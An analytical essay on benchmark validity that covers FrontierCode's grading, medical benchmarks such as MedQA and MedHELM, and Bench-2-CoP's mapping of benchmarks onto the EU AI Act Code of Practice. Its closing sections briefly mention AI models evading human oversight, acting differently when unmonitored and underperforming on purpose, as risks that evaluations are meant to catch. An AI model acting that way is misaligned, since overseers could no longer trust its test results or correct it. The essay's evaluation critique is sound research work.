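It also makes the tests less rigid by having a language model adjust them to details such as the function names that the coding model chose. A good patch would therefore not automatically fail because it lacks a function called `get_annotation`. Task authors also write alternative correct solutions and deliberately bad ones to check whether the grading can tell them apart. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement for Verified. However, the figure comes from their own analysis, and they use it both for wrongly accepted patches and for all grading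 errors.

Exposure is a smaller problem but still possible. Cognition keeps the tasks private, but they come from public projects, and some reference solutions are identical to public pull requests. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that a run in that version scores zero if the model appears to have looked up a solution online.

Coverage is also broader, with more languages and, in version 2.0, more kinds of work, including security and performance. But the projects are still open source, with maintainers who were willing to take part. The main results for the first version came from the 100 hardest of the 150 tasks, so the mix of tasks depended more on difficulty than on how often engineers do each kind of work.

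### What a merge judgement adds

One of the original FrontierCode tasks asks for a function that the code should use to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was exactly what the maintainer wanted, but the patch failed a blocker because the later lines would go to the wrong place if someone changed where the function sends its output.

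A maintainer might well reject this patch, and for a better reason than an arbitrary function name. But another maintainer might accept it with a comment. Written criteria make grading more consistent, but they don't show that other maintainers would agree with them. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so maintainers probably disagree a lot.

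More blockers also mean more chances to reject a good patch. If each blocker has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a good patch, ten blockers will reject about 10% of good patches and 14 will reject about 13%. The language models that review style and adjust tests can also make mistakes, such as changing a test so much that it accepts a wrong solution.

FrontierCode may also be stricter than actual maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the project's own pull request, up from 60% in the first version. Some of the changes were clearly worthwhile, and one of Cognition's audits found a security flaw in a project's code. But a patch like the one the project accepted might now fail. Lu and colleagues gave no score for human programmers on the first version, so it is hard to know what a good score would be.

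### A vendor's own test

Cognition also trains coding models. In September 2026, its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the latest one with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. The model's result on the next version of the benchmark was less favorable.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
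| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 57.9% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% |

SWE-2 nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1 but scored less than half as much as Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, a test with more detailed instructions. FrontierCode 1.1 was probably worse at separating the best models from the rest. Cognition may also have tuned SWE-2 to FrontierCode, its own benchmark, but the results for Kimi K3, the model from which it trained SWE-2, make this less likely. SWE-2 and Kimi K3 both fell by about 26 points between the two versions of FrontierCode, and SWE-2 stayed about six points ahead. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing results in which its own model dropped from third to sixth out of eight.

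The conflict of interest affects which skills the benchmark rewards as well as the scores. Cognition has chosen to emphasise working independently from brief requests, which is what it sells Devin to do. This may be a sensible choice, since many users want the same thing, but a company that gives its agents detailed specifications could reasonably choose another test. A company that both writes grading criteria and trains models could also teach its models to meet similar criteria without leaking any tasks. There is no evidence that Cognition did this, but outsiders would find it hard to check.

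Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" and takes its results from Cognition. Because SWE-bench Verified's items were public, METR could test the benchmark against maintainers' judgements without its makers' help, but the answers had also ended up in training data. Cognition could allow a similar test of its private benchmark by giving an outside group a random sample of tasks and patches, and having maintainers who did not write the criteria decide which patches they would merge.

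## Medical benchmarks: from exam questions to a map of clinical tasks

Patient records show what cases doctors see and what they decide, so researchers can check a medical benchmark against them. Most early benchmarks, however, took their questions from exams. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) combined six existing question sets with a new set of health questions that people search for online. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams and 40% on hospital data. The most common benchmark was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US licensing exam.

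Licensing exams work reasonably well for people because candidates have also trained with patients and examiners have spent decades comparing exam results with later performance. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams work the same way for language models.

### Domain weights from patient records

Medicine is easier to map than most domains because doctors and librarians have already classified its contents. ICD classifies diseases, RxNorm lists drugs, LOINC covers laboratory tests, and UMLS links these and other vocabularies. Clinical skill also has standard descriptions, such as Miller's pyramid, which runs from knowing facts to acting competently in practice.

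Alaa and colleagues used these vocabularies to compare MedQA with notes from a large academic hospital. Software picked out the medical concepts in each question and note, and the team sorted both into 15 clinical scenarios, such as diagnosis or managing a treatment. MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The real notes also contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand, whereas exam writers include little that the candidate doesn't need.

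Evaluators can use the same procedure to set domain weights. They choose a patient population, sort its records into cells, and weight each cell by its share of the records. Suppose 70% of a hospital's decisions concern treatment and 30% diagnosis, while a benchmark has the opposite mix. A model that gets 90% of diagnoses and 60% of treatments right will score 81% on the benchmark but 69% after reweighting. Reweighting requires no new items if both cells already have enough.

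The weights still depend on whether one counts notes or patients. A patient who spends three weeks in hospital may generate twenty progress notes, while someone with a sore throat generates one. Frequency also differs from importance. Meningitis is rare, but a model that misses it does more harm than one that misses a cold, and one can't determine from records alone how much extra weight it should get. A large academic hospital sees unusual patients, so a rural clinic would need its own weights.

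*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks and compared them with national data on outpatient care. Of the questions, 72.7% were low-risk and 91.9% were single messages with no follow-up. Outpatient visits are a sensible source of weights for a tool that doctors use in clinics, but they are less suitable for a chatbot. Many people consult a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor at all, and visit records leave out those who stay at home.

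### Exam answers and decisions in patient notes

Alaa and colleagues also tested whether MedQA scores predict performance on real cases. For each question, they found ten notes written by doctors in which the assessment and plan section contained the correct answer, usually a drug or a diagnosis. The models had to reach the doctor's decision from the rest of the note, without a list of options. The first three columns below come from their study. The last is calculated from those three, assuming every question contributed the same number of notes.

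| Model | MedQA | All patient notes | Notes matched to questions it got right | Notes matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

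Alaa and colleagues compare the second and third columns of figures, see little improvement, and conclude that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict a right decision on a similar patient. But the second column includes the same notes as the third, which hides part of the difference. Comparing the last two columns is fairer and more favorable to MedQA. PMY MedLlama was right about 45% of the time on notes matched to questions it had answered correctly, and 9% of the time on the others. Some of this gap may exist only because common diagnoses are easier in both formats. For GPT-4, a right answer on MedQA had almost no predictive value, but GPT-4 often gave no answer at all to the real notes.

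Across the seven models, the correlation between MedQA accuracy and accuracy on patient notes is about −0.06, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.78 to 0.73. Seven models are too few to show whether a higher exam score goes with better decisions.

The drop in accuracy from exam to notes is also hard to interpret, because the notes were both messier than the exam questions and had no answer options. Every model did worse on MedQA when the team added more options, so the format probably explains part of the drop. Giving models the real notes with a list of options would separate the two causes. The criterion has a weakness too, since the drug a doctor actually chose isn't always the only good one.

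### How MedHELM drew its map

MedHELM is the clearest example of a benchmark built from a map of tasks. It builds on HELM, a general benchmark from Stanford. In 2022, HELM set out a grid of 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, and seven metrics, such as accuracy and toxicity. It had results for 98 of the 112 combinations (87.5%). It also raised the share of core scenarios on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96.0%. These percentages measure how much of HELM's own grid was filled, not how much of what people do with language models the grid includes.

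Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) began *MedHELM* with tasks from a published review of how researchers had evaluated language models in healthcare. With one clinician's help, they arranged 98 tasks into 21 subcategories and five categories. They then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, 26 of whom worked at Stanford. The clinicians assigned each subcategory to a category, rated how well the list covered routine medical work, and suggested changes. The final map has five categories, 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

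The clinicians put 96.7% of the subcategories in the intended category, and Bedi and colleagues take this as evidence that the map reflects how healthcare professionals think about their work. But the test was easy, since someone with no clinical training could guess that "documenting patient visits" belongs under "clinical note generation". The result shows that the labels are clear, but not whether the map leaves out large parts of medicine.

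The coverage ratings, which averaged 4.21 out of 5, and the 107 comments are more relevant. According to Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), the survey led the team to add 23 tasks. If 29 people could find that many missing tasks in about half an hour, others would probably find more. The respondents were also clinicians, while office staff and billing specialists do most of the work in the administration category.

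The team next assigned existing datasets to subcategories by purpose. MedAlign, for example, includes requests to summarise a patient's asthma care, but the team put it under decision support because the summaries help doctors choose treatments. The team added prompts and a scoring method to medical data that had no ready-made test, and created datasets, mostly from hospital records, for subcategories that had none. The version published in *Nature Medicine*, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), has 37 benchmarks, of which 19 already existed, five came from reworked data and 13 were new. The scores below are the lowest and highest averages among nine models on a scale from 0 to 1.

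| Category | Subcategories | Benchmarks | Newly made | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Clinical note generation | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Medical research assistance | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.53 to 0.63 |

The map led the team to add tasks that an exam writer would have little reason to include. It had its biggest effect on administration, where the team found only one usable dataset, on billing codes, and added four. Three of those four test whether a model can identify which patients should go to a hospice, an ear, nose and throat specialist or a particular clinic. The new benchmarks for patient communication include one on finding passages in teenagers' notes that their parents should not see.

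The 2025 version had 35 benchmarks. Before publication, Bedi and colleagues added MedQA and a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Both went into decision support, which already had the most benchmarks. The largest subcategory grew from five benchmarks to seven, while 15 of the 22 subcategories still had only one.

### Whether the map changes the ranking

MedHELM's results suggest that exam scores are related to performance on clinical tasks, although Nigam Shah, who leads the project, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that testing models on exam questions "doesn't tell us anything about what matters". Across the nine models, the rank correlation between MedQA scores and overall MedHELM results is about 0.8, but with so few models the true value could be much lower. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 tied for first on MedHELM, each winning 66% of comparisons with other models.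 On MedQA, o3-mini also came first, with a score of 0.92, but GPT-4o was second there and fifth on MedHELM.

Exam scores correlated less strongly with administration scores, at about 0.5. The two Claude models scored highest in that category, with 0.63 to o3-mini's 0.61. A hospital choosing a model for referrals and billing might therefore pick a different one after consulting the map, but a gap of 0.02 is a weak reason to do so.

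Bedi and colleagues report larger differences from general leaderboards. GPT-4o was at the 80th percentile on LM Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and at the 56th on MedHELM. They conclude that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict medical performance. But LM Arena ranked 224 models and MedHELM ranked nine, all of them strong at the time, so an average model among the nine gets a lower percentile than it would on LM Arena. Among the six models in the comparison, GPT-4o rose from sixth on LM Arena to fifth on MedHELM, despite its lower percentile. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from fourth to sixth, and o3-mini rose from fifth to second.

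The differences between categories are even harder to interpret. All six note-writing benchmarks used language models as judges, which gave the answers they scored an average of about 4.2 out of 5. All five administration benchmarks used automatic matching against a reference, which gives a wrong referral no credit. Models may well write notes better than they handle referrals, but the two scoring methods could produce the same pattern even if models were equally good at both. The team could test this by scoring some tasks in each category both ways.

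### What complete coverage leaves out

Each of MedHELM's 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, but one dataset is weak evidence about a whole subcategory, as the administration results show. The nine models scored between 0.19 and 0.35 on billing codes but between 0.78 and 0.91 on questions about referrals to one clinic. Administration would have looked nearly hopeless if billing codes had been its only dataset, and nearly solved if the referral questions had been. Fifteen subcategories have only one dataset, so a gap like this could not show up there. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions.

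Some cells have benchmarks that only loosely match their names. "Scheduling resources and staff" includes arranging shifts and managing equipment, but the five administration benchmarks concern referrals, billing codes and questions about earlier notes. None of the eight communication benchmarks is described as testing translation, which is one of the tasks on the map. Coverage of individual tasks is clearly incomplete. If each benchmark tested a different task, 84 of the 121 tasks would have no benchmark. Some benchmarks test several tasks, so the real number depends on how they overlap.

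The map lists what healthcare staff do, so it has no obvious place for a patient who asks a chatbot for advice without involving a doctor. HealthBench, which OpenAI built from 5,000 health conversations, tests this use. In the September 2026 release notes for MedHELM, the developers write that they are considering new subcategories for HealthBench and ask users whether adding it would be valuable. It would be a useful addition, but the need for new subcategories means the original 22 were complete only for a domain narrower than "medical tasks".

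Overall MedHELM results count every benchmark equally, so each category's weight is its share of the benchmarks. Decision support makes up 32% of the total and administration 14%. Nobody derived these weights from patient records or from how staff spend their time. For these nine models, the choice of weights hardly affects the top of the ranking. If each category counted for 20%, o3-mini would average 0.76 and DeepSeek R1 0.75, with the next three models between 0.73 and 0.74. The weights would matter more for a model that was excellent at decision support and poor at administration.

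According to CRFM's *MedHELM* documentation, anyone can rerun the 16 public benchmarks, people with credentials can also run the seven restricted ones, and only authorised members of an organisation can run the 14 private ones. The private group includes all 13 benchmarks that the team created, so the parts of the map that MedHELM was first to fill are the hardest for others to verify. In administration, an outside group could rerun only the billing benchmark. Keeping the data private protects patients and prevents models from training on the answers. Developers can submit models for the team to test, but a submission produces only a score, so outsiders can't look for faulty items.

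### Three models as judges

Thirteen of the benchmarks require free text, such as a note or a reply to a patient. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings. All three judges are also among the nine models that MedHELM ranks.

To check the judges, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers from two of the 13 benchmarks. The judges' agreement with the clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' average agreement with each other was 0.43. The 95% interval for the first figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which is far too wide to support Bedi and colleagues' claim that the judges agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other. On ACI-Bench, a test of writing notes from conversations, the judges' agreement with the clinicians was lower than the clinicians'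 agreement with each other, at 0.31 against 0.46.

The comparison also favours the judges. Bedi and colleagues compared the judges' average with the clinicians' average, but compared the clinicians with one another in pairs. Averages contain less noise than individual ratings, so they tend to agree better even if the judges are no better at rating than a typical clinician.

Bedi and colleagues tried other combinations of judges and got similar rankings on most of the 13 benchmarks. This makes it unlikely that one unusual judge determined the results, but all the judges could still share a bias.

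### From answering questions to helping people

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) lists the assumptions that must hold before we can infer much from an exam score about a model that helps doctors choose tests. In an exam, the question contains all the necessary information, the model answers once, and its answer counts as the final decision. On a ward, doctors start with incomplete information, order tests, go back to the model with the results, and make the final decision themselves. Many of MedHELM's benchmarks use real records, which are less tidy than exam questions, but most still present one request and score one answer.

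MedAgentBench comes closer to clinical work by having models retrieve data, order tests and prescribe drugs in a simulated record system. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 69.67%, while o3-mini, joint first on MedHELM, came sixth with 51.67%. For the seven models tested on both benchmarks, the rank correlation is only about 0.2. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and some may have failed because they were bad at operating the software. Such failures are still relevant to whether a model would work as a hospital agent, since it would need to operate the software there.

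Newer models show a similar change in order. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which Gemini led on licensing questions with 97.4%, but GPT led on realistic health conversations with 88.0%, against 79.3% for Gemini. The specialised tool OpenEvidence was eight points behind Gemini on the exam and 17 behind on the conversations. The three products ranked in roughly the same order on both tests, but their exam scores were closer together, as one would expect when the best models score near the maximum. These comparisons between tests don't measure what happens to patients.

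The best evidence on real users comes from a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025). The study gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked. When the models received the descriptions directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

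The models evidently had enough knowledge, but much of it was lost in conversation. Participants left out important details and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. A benchmark that gives the model a complete description cannot detect either problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, and found that the simulations did not predict the failures of real participants. Adding an artificial conversation to a benchmark may therefore not be enough.

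The participants acted out written cases rather than seeking help for their own symptoms, and later models may be better at asking for missing details. The study tested only three models, so it can't show whether higher benchmark scores lead to better results for users. It does show that a model can score very high without measurably benefiting users. To estimate how scores relate to user results, researchers would have to run the same study with many models of different ability, which would cost far more than adding another dataset to MedHELM.

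## Mapping benchmarks onto the EU AI Act's Code of Practice

MedHELM consulted clinicians to map medical tasks, but a map of the risks of advanced AI can start from a legal document. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", harms that could spread across a whole society. A Code of Practice written by independent experts explains how developers can meet this requirement and lists abilities and tendencies that could make a model dangerous. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the items on this list and found none for some of the most worrying ones.

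### From the Code to a count

The map has 22 cells. Thirteen are capabilities, or things a model can do, including offensive hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, planning, using tools, evading human oversight and carrying out AI research. The other nine are propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as stating falsehoods as fact ("hallucination"), discriminating, breaking the law or colluding with other AI systems. The Code also lists circumstances that affect risk, such as how many people use a model. Prandi and colleagues left these out, which is reasonable because asking a model questions can't measure how many users it has.

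The team searched public documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks that the companies used. It kept five and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test that none of the companies had reported, to see whether it covered the risks better.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | In the expert sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 317 |
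| BBQ | Questions designed to reveal social stereotypes | 58,492 | 160 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 10,962 | 30 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 | 30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult questions written by experts | 2,500 | 30 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 790 | 30 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, then read each question with its answer and listed the cells that the question tests. For example, one question from Humanity's Last Exam shows a player, a boulder and a goal on a grid. The task is to find the shortest series of moves that gets the boulder to the goal, and the solution has 16 moves. Gemini labelled the question as a test of long-horizon planning only.

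To check the labels, five researchers with backgrounds in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled 597 of the questions. Gemini matched them better than GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 did, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The experts who reviewed 445 benchmarks agreed with each other much less. But only about 120 of the 597 questions were labelled by more than one researcher, and the paper doesn't report how well those researchers agreed.

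### What the count found

The next table shows the largest cells and some of the smallest. The average share is the percentage of a benchmark's questions that received the label, averaged over the six benchmarks, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700.

| Cell | Questions | Average share | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 106,680 | 61.6% | MMLU (83%) |
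| Lack of performance reliability | 36,058 | 31.2% | MMLU (77%) |
| Discriminatory bias | 55,831 | 17.2% | BBQ (97%) |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,852 | 12.3% | Humanity's Last Exam (100%) |
| Processing multiple modalities | 10,002 | 7.9% | MMLU (66%) |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 824 | 0.2% | MMLU (98%) |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% | MMLU (94%) |
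| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% | MMLU (94%) |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.2% | TruthfulQA (100%) |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% | MMLU (80%) |

The averages of 61.6% and 31.2% are shares of all the questions in a benchmark, although Prandi and colleagues describe the averages as shares of the questions relevant to regulation. Together, all the averages add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels.

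Five cells had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, AI research and development, colluding with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. Prandi and colleagues conclude that current public benchmarks alone can't provide enough evidence for the risk assessment the Code requires.

### Questions on a topic that don't test it

An item gives nominal coverage of a cell if it matches the cell's topic but doesn't test the trait the cell describes. One way to check is to imagine two models that differ only in that trait and ask whether they would answer the item differently.

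Most of the questions in the "multiple modalities" cell fail this check because they only describe images in words, as when a geometry problem explains a diagram. The cell concerns processing images, audio and video as well as text, but a model that had never processed an image could answer these questions. Prandi and colleagues point this out and call the count highly misleading.

The hallucination cell has a similar problem. It includes 88,648 MMLU questions because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. But MMLU is multiple choice, so a model has to pick an option even when it can't work out the answer. A model that would otherwise abstain could make the same mistakes as one that habitually invents facts. A better test would allow "I don't know" as an answer. TruthfulQA's questions are more relevant because they are designed to elicit common falsehoods, but they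 make up only 0.7% of the cell.

Most questions in the misalignment cell come from MMLU's philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still ignore what its user wants.

The classifier's instructions encouraged this kind of match. Gemini was to apply a label if a question directly tested the attribute, if a correct answer required it, or if the question's main concern related to it. The last condition includes questions that are merely about the topic. The instructions' example of a bias test is a question about the effects of racial bias in hiring, which a prejudiced model could answer correctly. BBQ's questions instead describe ambiguous situations in which a model may rely on a stereotype, so a prejudiced model and a fair one should give different answers.

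The kappas can't show whether this rule is too generous, because the experts followed the same three conditions.

Nominal coverage is most misleading when Prandi and colleagues combine the cells to estimate coverage of the Code's four main systemic risks. The Code doesn't say which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so they made the assignments themselves and added up the questions.

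| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Reported coverage | Questions in the most relevant cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 on autonomy or self-reasoning |

The 88.2% is too high, partly because a question with two labels counts twice, but mainly because 104,640 of the 171,846 come from the hallucination cell. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A wrong answer to a history question doesn't fit that definition. Counting only the 642 questions on manipulation itself lowers coverage to 0.3%, and manipulation then looks about as neglected as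 the other three risks. Prandi and colleagues concluded that the industry was well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotyping. Their data support this for stereotyping, because of BBQ, but not for misinformation.

### Where the zeros come from

A zero on a coverage map can mean that no test exists or that the researchers left out the tests that do. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding and mathematics tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety. Four of the five companies had reported results on the coding test HumanEval and four on the mathematics test GSM8K, whereas only two had reported results on each of CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ. So the map doesn't fully show which tests developers were using as evidence.

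Some of the exclusions are hard to justify. Under the classifier's instructions, writing Python code to analyse data counts as tool use, so adding HumanEval would presumably have enlarged that cell. Prandi and colleagues also listed but excluded tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used. These tests seem far more relevant to the CBRN cell than a test of everyday knowledge.

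At least one public test of AI research and development already existed. OpenAI had released MLE-bench in October 2024, the year before *Bench-2-CoP*. It enters AI agents in 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where they prepare data, train models and submit predictions. The competitions cover only part of AI research, since the organisers have already chosen the problem and the measure of success. But MLE-bench tests the capability much more directly than any MMLU question could, and including it would have put items in a cell that the map shows as empty.

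Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and say they wanted to show the gap between what the Code requires and what companies publicly use as evidence. Elsewhere they are less careful, and write that the field has no standardised way to detect the missing capabilities. The abstract of *Bench-2-CoP* reports zero coverage "in the entire benchmark corpus", meaning the six benchmarks. Caban, who cites the paper as an example of poor content validity, reports zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", which extends the finding from those six benchmarks to all public ones.

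Developers were also running their own tests for some of the nearly empty cells. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reporting with one of the Code's requirements, and the evidence it cites includes cyber and CBRN evaluations. Because such tests exist, an empty cell doesn't show that developers ignored the risk, though outsiders may find the tests harder to check than public benchmarks.

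### Checking a classifier on rare categories

The sample of 597 questions is big enough to check the common labels but not the rare ones. According to Gemini, the corpus has 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities, 29 in MMLU and two in Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers sampled 317 of MMLU's 115,700 questions and 30 of the exam's 2,500, so the expected number of these cyber questions in the sample is

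29 × 317 / 115,700 + 2 × 30 / 2,500 ≈ 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10

There is about a 90% chance that the sample contains no cyber questions, so a classifier that couldn't recognise them at all would probably have had the same kappa.

Gemini may have missed questions that belong in the empty cells. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a significant margin of error, but nobody measured the error rate for those cells. Suppose the experts also found no questions about evading oversight in their sample of 597. If that had been a simple random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of such questions would be about 0.5%, or nearly 1,000 of the 194,955 questions in the corpus.

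The small counts could also be too high. If Gemini wrongly applied the CBRN label to one question in 10,000, it would produce about 19 false matches, more than the 17 questions in the cell.

These problems would take fairly little work to fix. Experts could read all 79 questions in the five smallest non-empty cells and remove the false matches. To look for missed questions, they could search the rest of the corpus by keyword or with a more lenient classifier, and oversample the results. They could also test an empty cell by planting questions from other benchmarks that clearly belong there. If they planted 30 and Gemini found them all, its miss rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 10%, although planted questions may be easier to recognise than naturally occurring ones. Agreement should then be reported separately for each cell, because a pooled kappa mostly reflects the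 common cells.

A larger cell also looks wrong. Gemini labelled 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, or 74% of the exam, as tests of the tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It gave this label to none of the other 192,455 questions in the corpus. It also gave 1,852 of the exam's questions the hallucination label and 1,855 the reliability label, so the same questions may have received all three. Three quarters of a general academic exam are unlikely to test whether a model is inclined to do harm, so a labelling error seems more likely.

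The expert sample might not have revealed such a fault. About 22 of the 30 questions sampled from the exam would have carried the label, roughly 3% of all propensity labels in the sample. Gemini's precision for propensities was 0.85, so the experts rejected about 15% of its propensity labels, and these 22 could easily be among them. Prandi and colleagues nevertheless praise the exam as the only benchmark that meaningfully tests this propensity, and the same questions supply more than half of their count for CBRN risk.

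### Training questions and totals

The map lists MMLU with 115,700 questions, but TIB's catalogue entry, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) dataset*, gives 15,908. The difference is almost certainly practice questions. TensorFlow's download page for the benchmark, *hendrycks_test*, lists 99,842 "auxiliary" training questions, and subtracting them from 115,700 leaves 15,858, close to TIB's figure. Evaluators don't normally score models on the auxiliary questions. The testing tool EvalScope, for example, scores models only on the test questions and uses a few others as worked examples.

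If this is right, about half of the 194,955 questions are not benchmark questions in the usual sense. Removing them would make bias the largest cell instead of hallucination. The hallucination cell would have at most 33,890 questions, made up of 18,032 from the other five benchmarks and all 15,858 remaining MMLU questions. The bias cell would have at least 54,465. BBQ would supply most of the remaining questions, so by number of questions the corpus would mainly test bias.

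The averages are more robust because MMLU is only one of the six benchmarks in them. Different results for MMLU could move the hallucination average from 61.6% to anywhere between 48.9% and 65.5%, but it would still be the highest.

The paper's totals also conflict. The hallucination cell has 104,640 questions in the summary table but 106,680 in the detailed one. The entries for multiple modalities add up to 10,002, but the printed total is 9,502. For Humanity's Last Exam, the propensity labels add up to 5,584, but the printed total is 3,717, which is the sum without the labels for harmful use and power-seeking. No other benchmark has questions in those two cells, so the team may have added or changed these labels late. Most of these discrepancies are too small to matter, but the last one is another reason to distrust the figure of 1,852.

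### The part that holds up

Prandi and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend on precise counts. Even if Gemini missed nine out of every ten cyber questions, the true number would be about 310, or 0.16% of the corpus. The zeros are also believable independently of the classifier, because exam questions can't test whether a model evades oversight. To test that, an evaluator has to give the model a task and observe how it behaves, for example whether it acts differently when it seems to be unmonitored.

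The map is good evidence that high scores on these six benchmarks are almost useless for judging cyber, CBRN or loss-of-control risks. This is not very surprising, since developers mostly report MMLU to show what a model knows, but it is a useful caution for anyone inclined to treat a long list of benchmark results as a safety assessment. Because the map covers only six benchmarks, we can't infer much from it about which tests the field as a whole lacks. Someone deciding what to build next would first need to look for existing tests outside the six.

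### Which Code, and what it requires

*Bench-2-CoP* doesn't specify which version of the Code it uses. The final version, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is dated July 10, 2025, and lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, one more of each than the paper's map. The added capability is causing persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. The final Code also separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values, which Prandi and colleagues treat as one propensity. They probably worked from the third draft, which the European Commission described that March in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example document based mainly on that draft, lists the same four systemic risks as their map. Updating the map would add a cell for fundamental rights and split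 another, but it wouldn't change the general picture.

Prandi and colleagues write that developers must evaluate the listed capabilities and propensities. In the final Code, these are potential sources of systemic risk that developers should consider when they identify risks, and the list isn't exhaustive. Developers do have to consider the four main risks. A developer therefore doesn't breach the Code just because a benchmark has no questions on a listed item, and a benchmark with questions on every item wouldn't be enough to satisfy the Code.

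Evaluating the model is only one of five parts of the required risk analysis. According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), developers also gather information that isn't specific to the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate the risk, and monitor the model after release. Even following the whole Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the AI Act.

The Code also sets standards for the evaluations, and these go well beyond coverage:

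- *Internal validity.* Results should be as accurate as possible in the test setting. This includes reliability, for example through large samples and repeated runs, but also keeping test data out of training.
- *External validity.* Results should be usable as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.
- *Reproducibility.* Other researchers should be able to obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.
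- *Elicitation.* Developers have to try hard to bring out what the model can do, at least matching the skill of the people who might misuse it. They also have to reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose.

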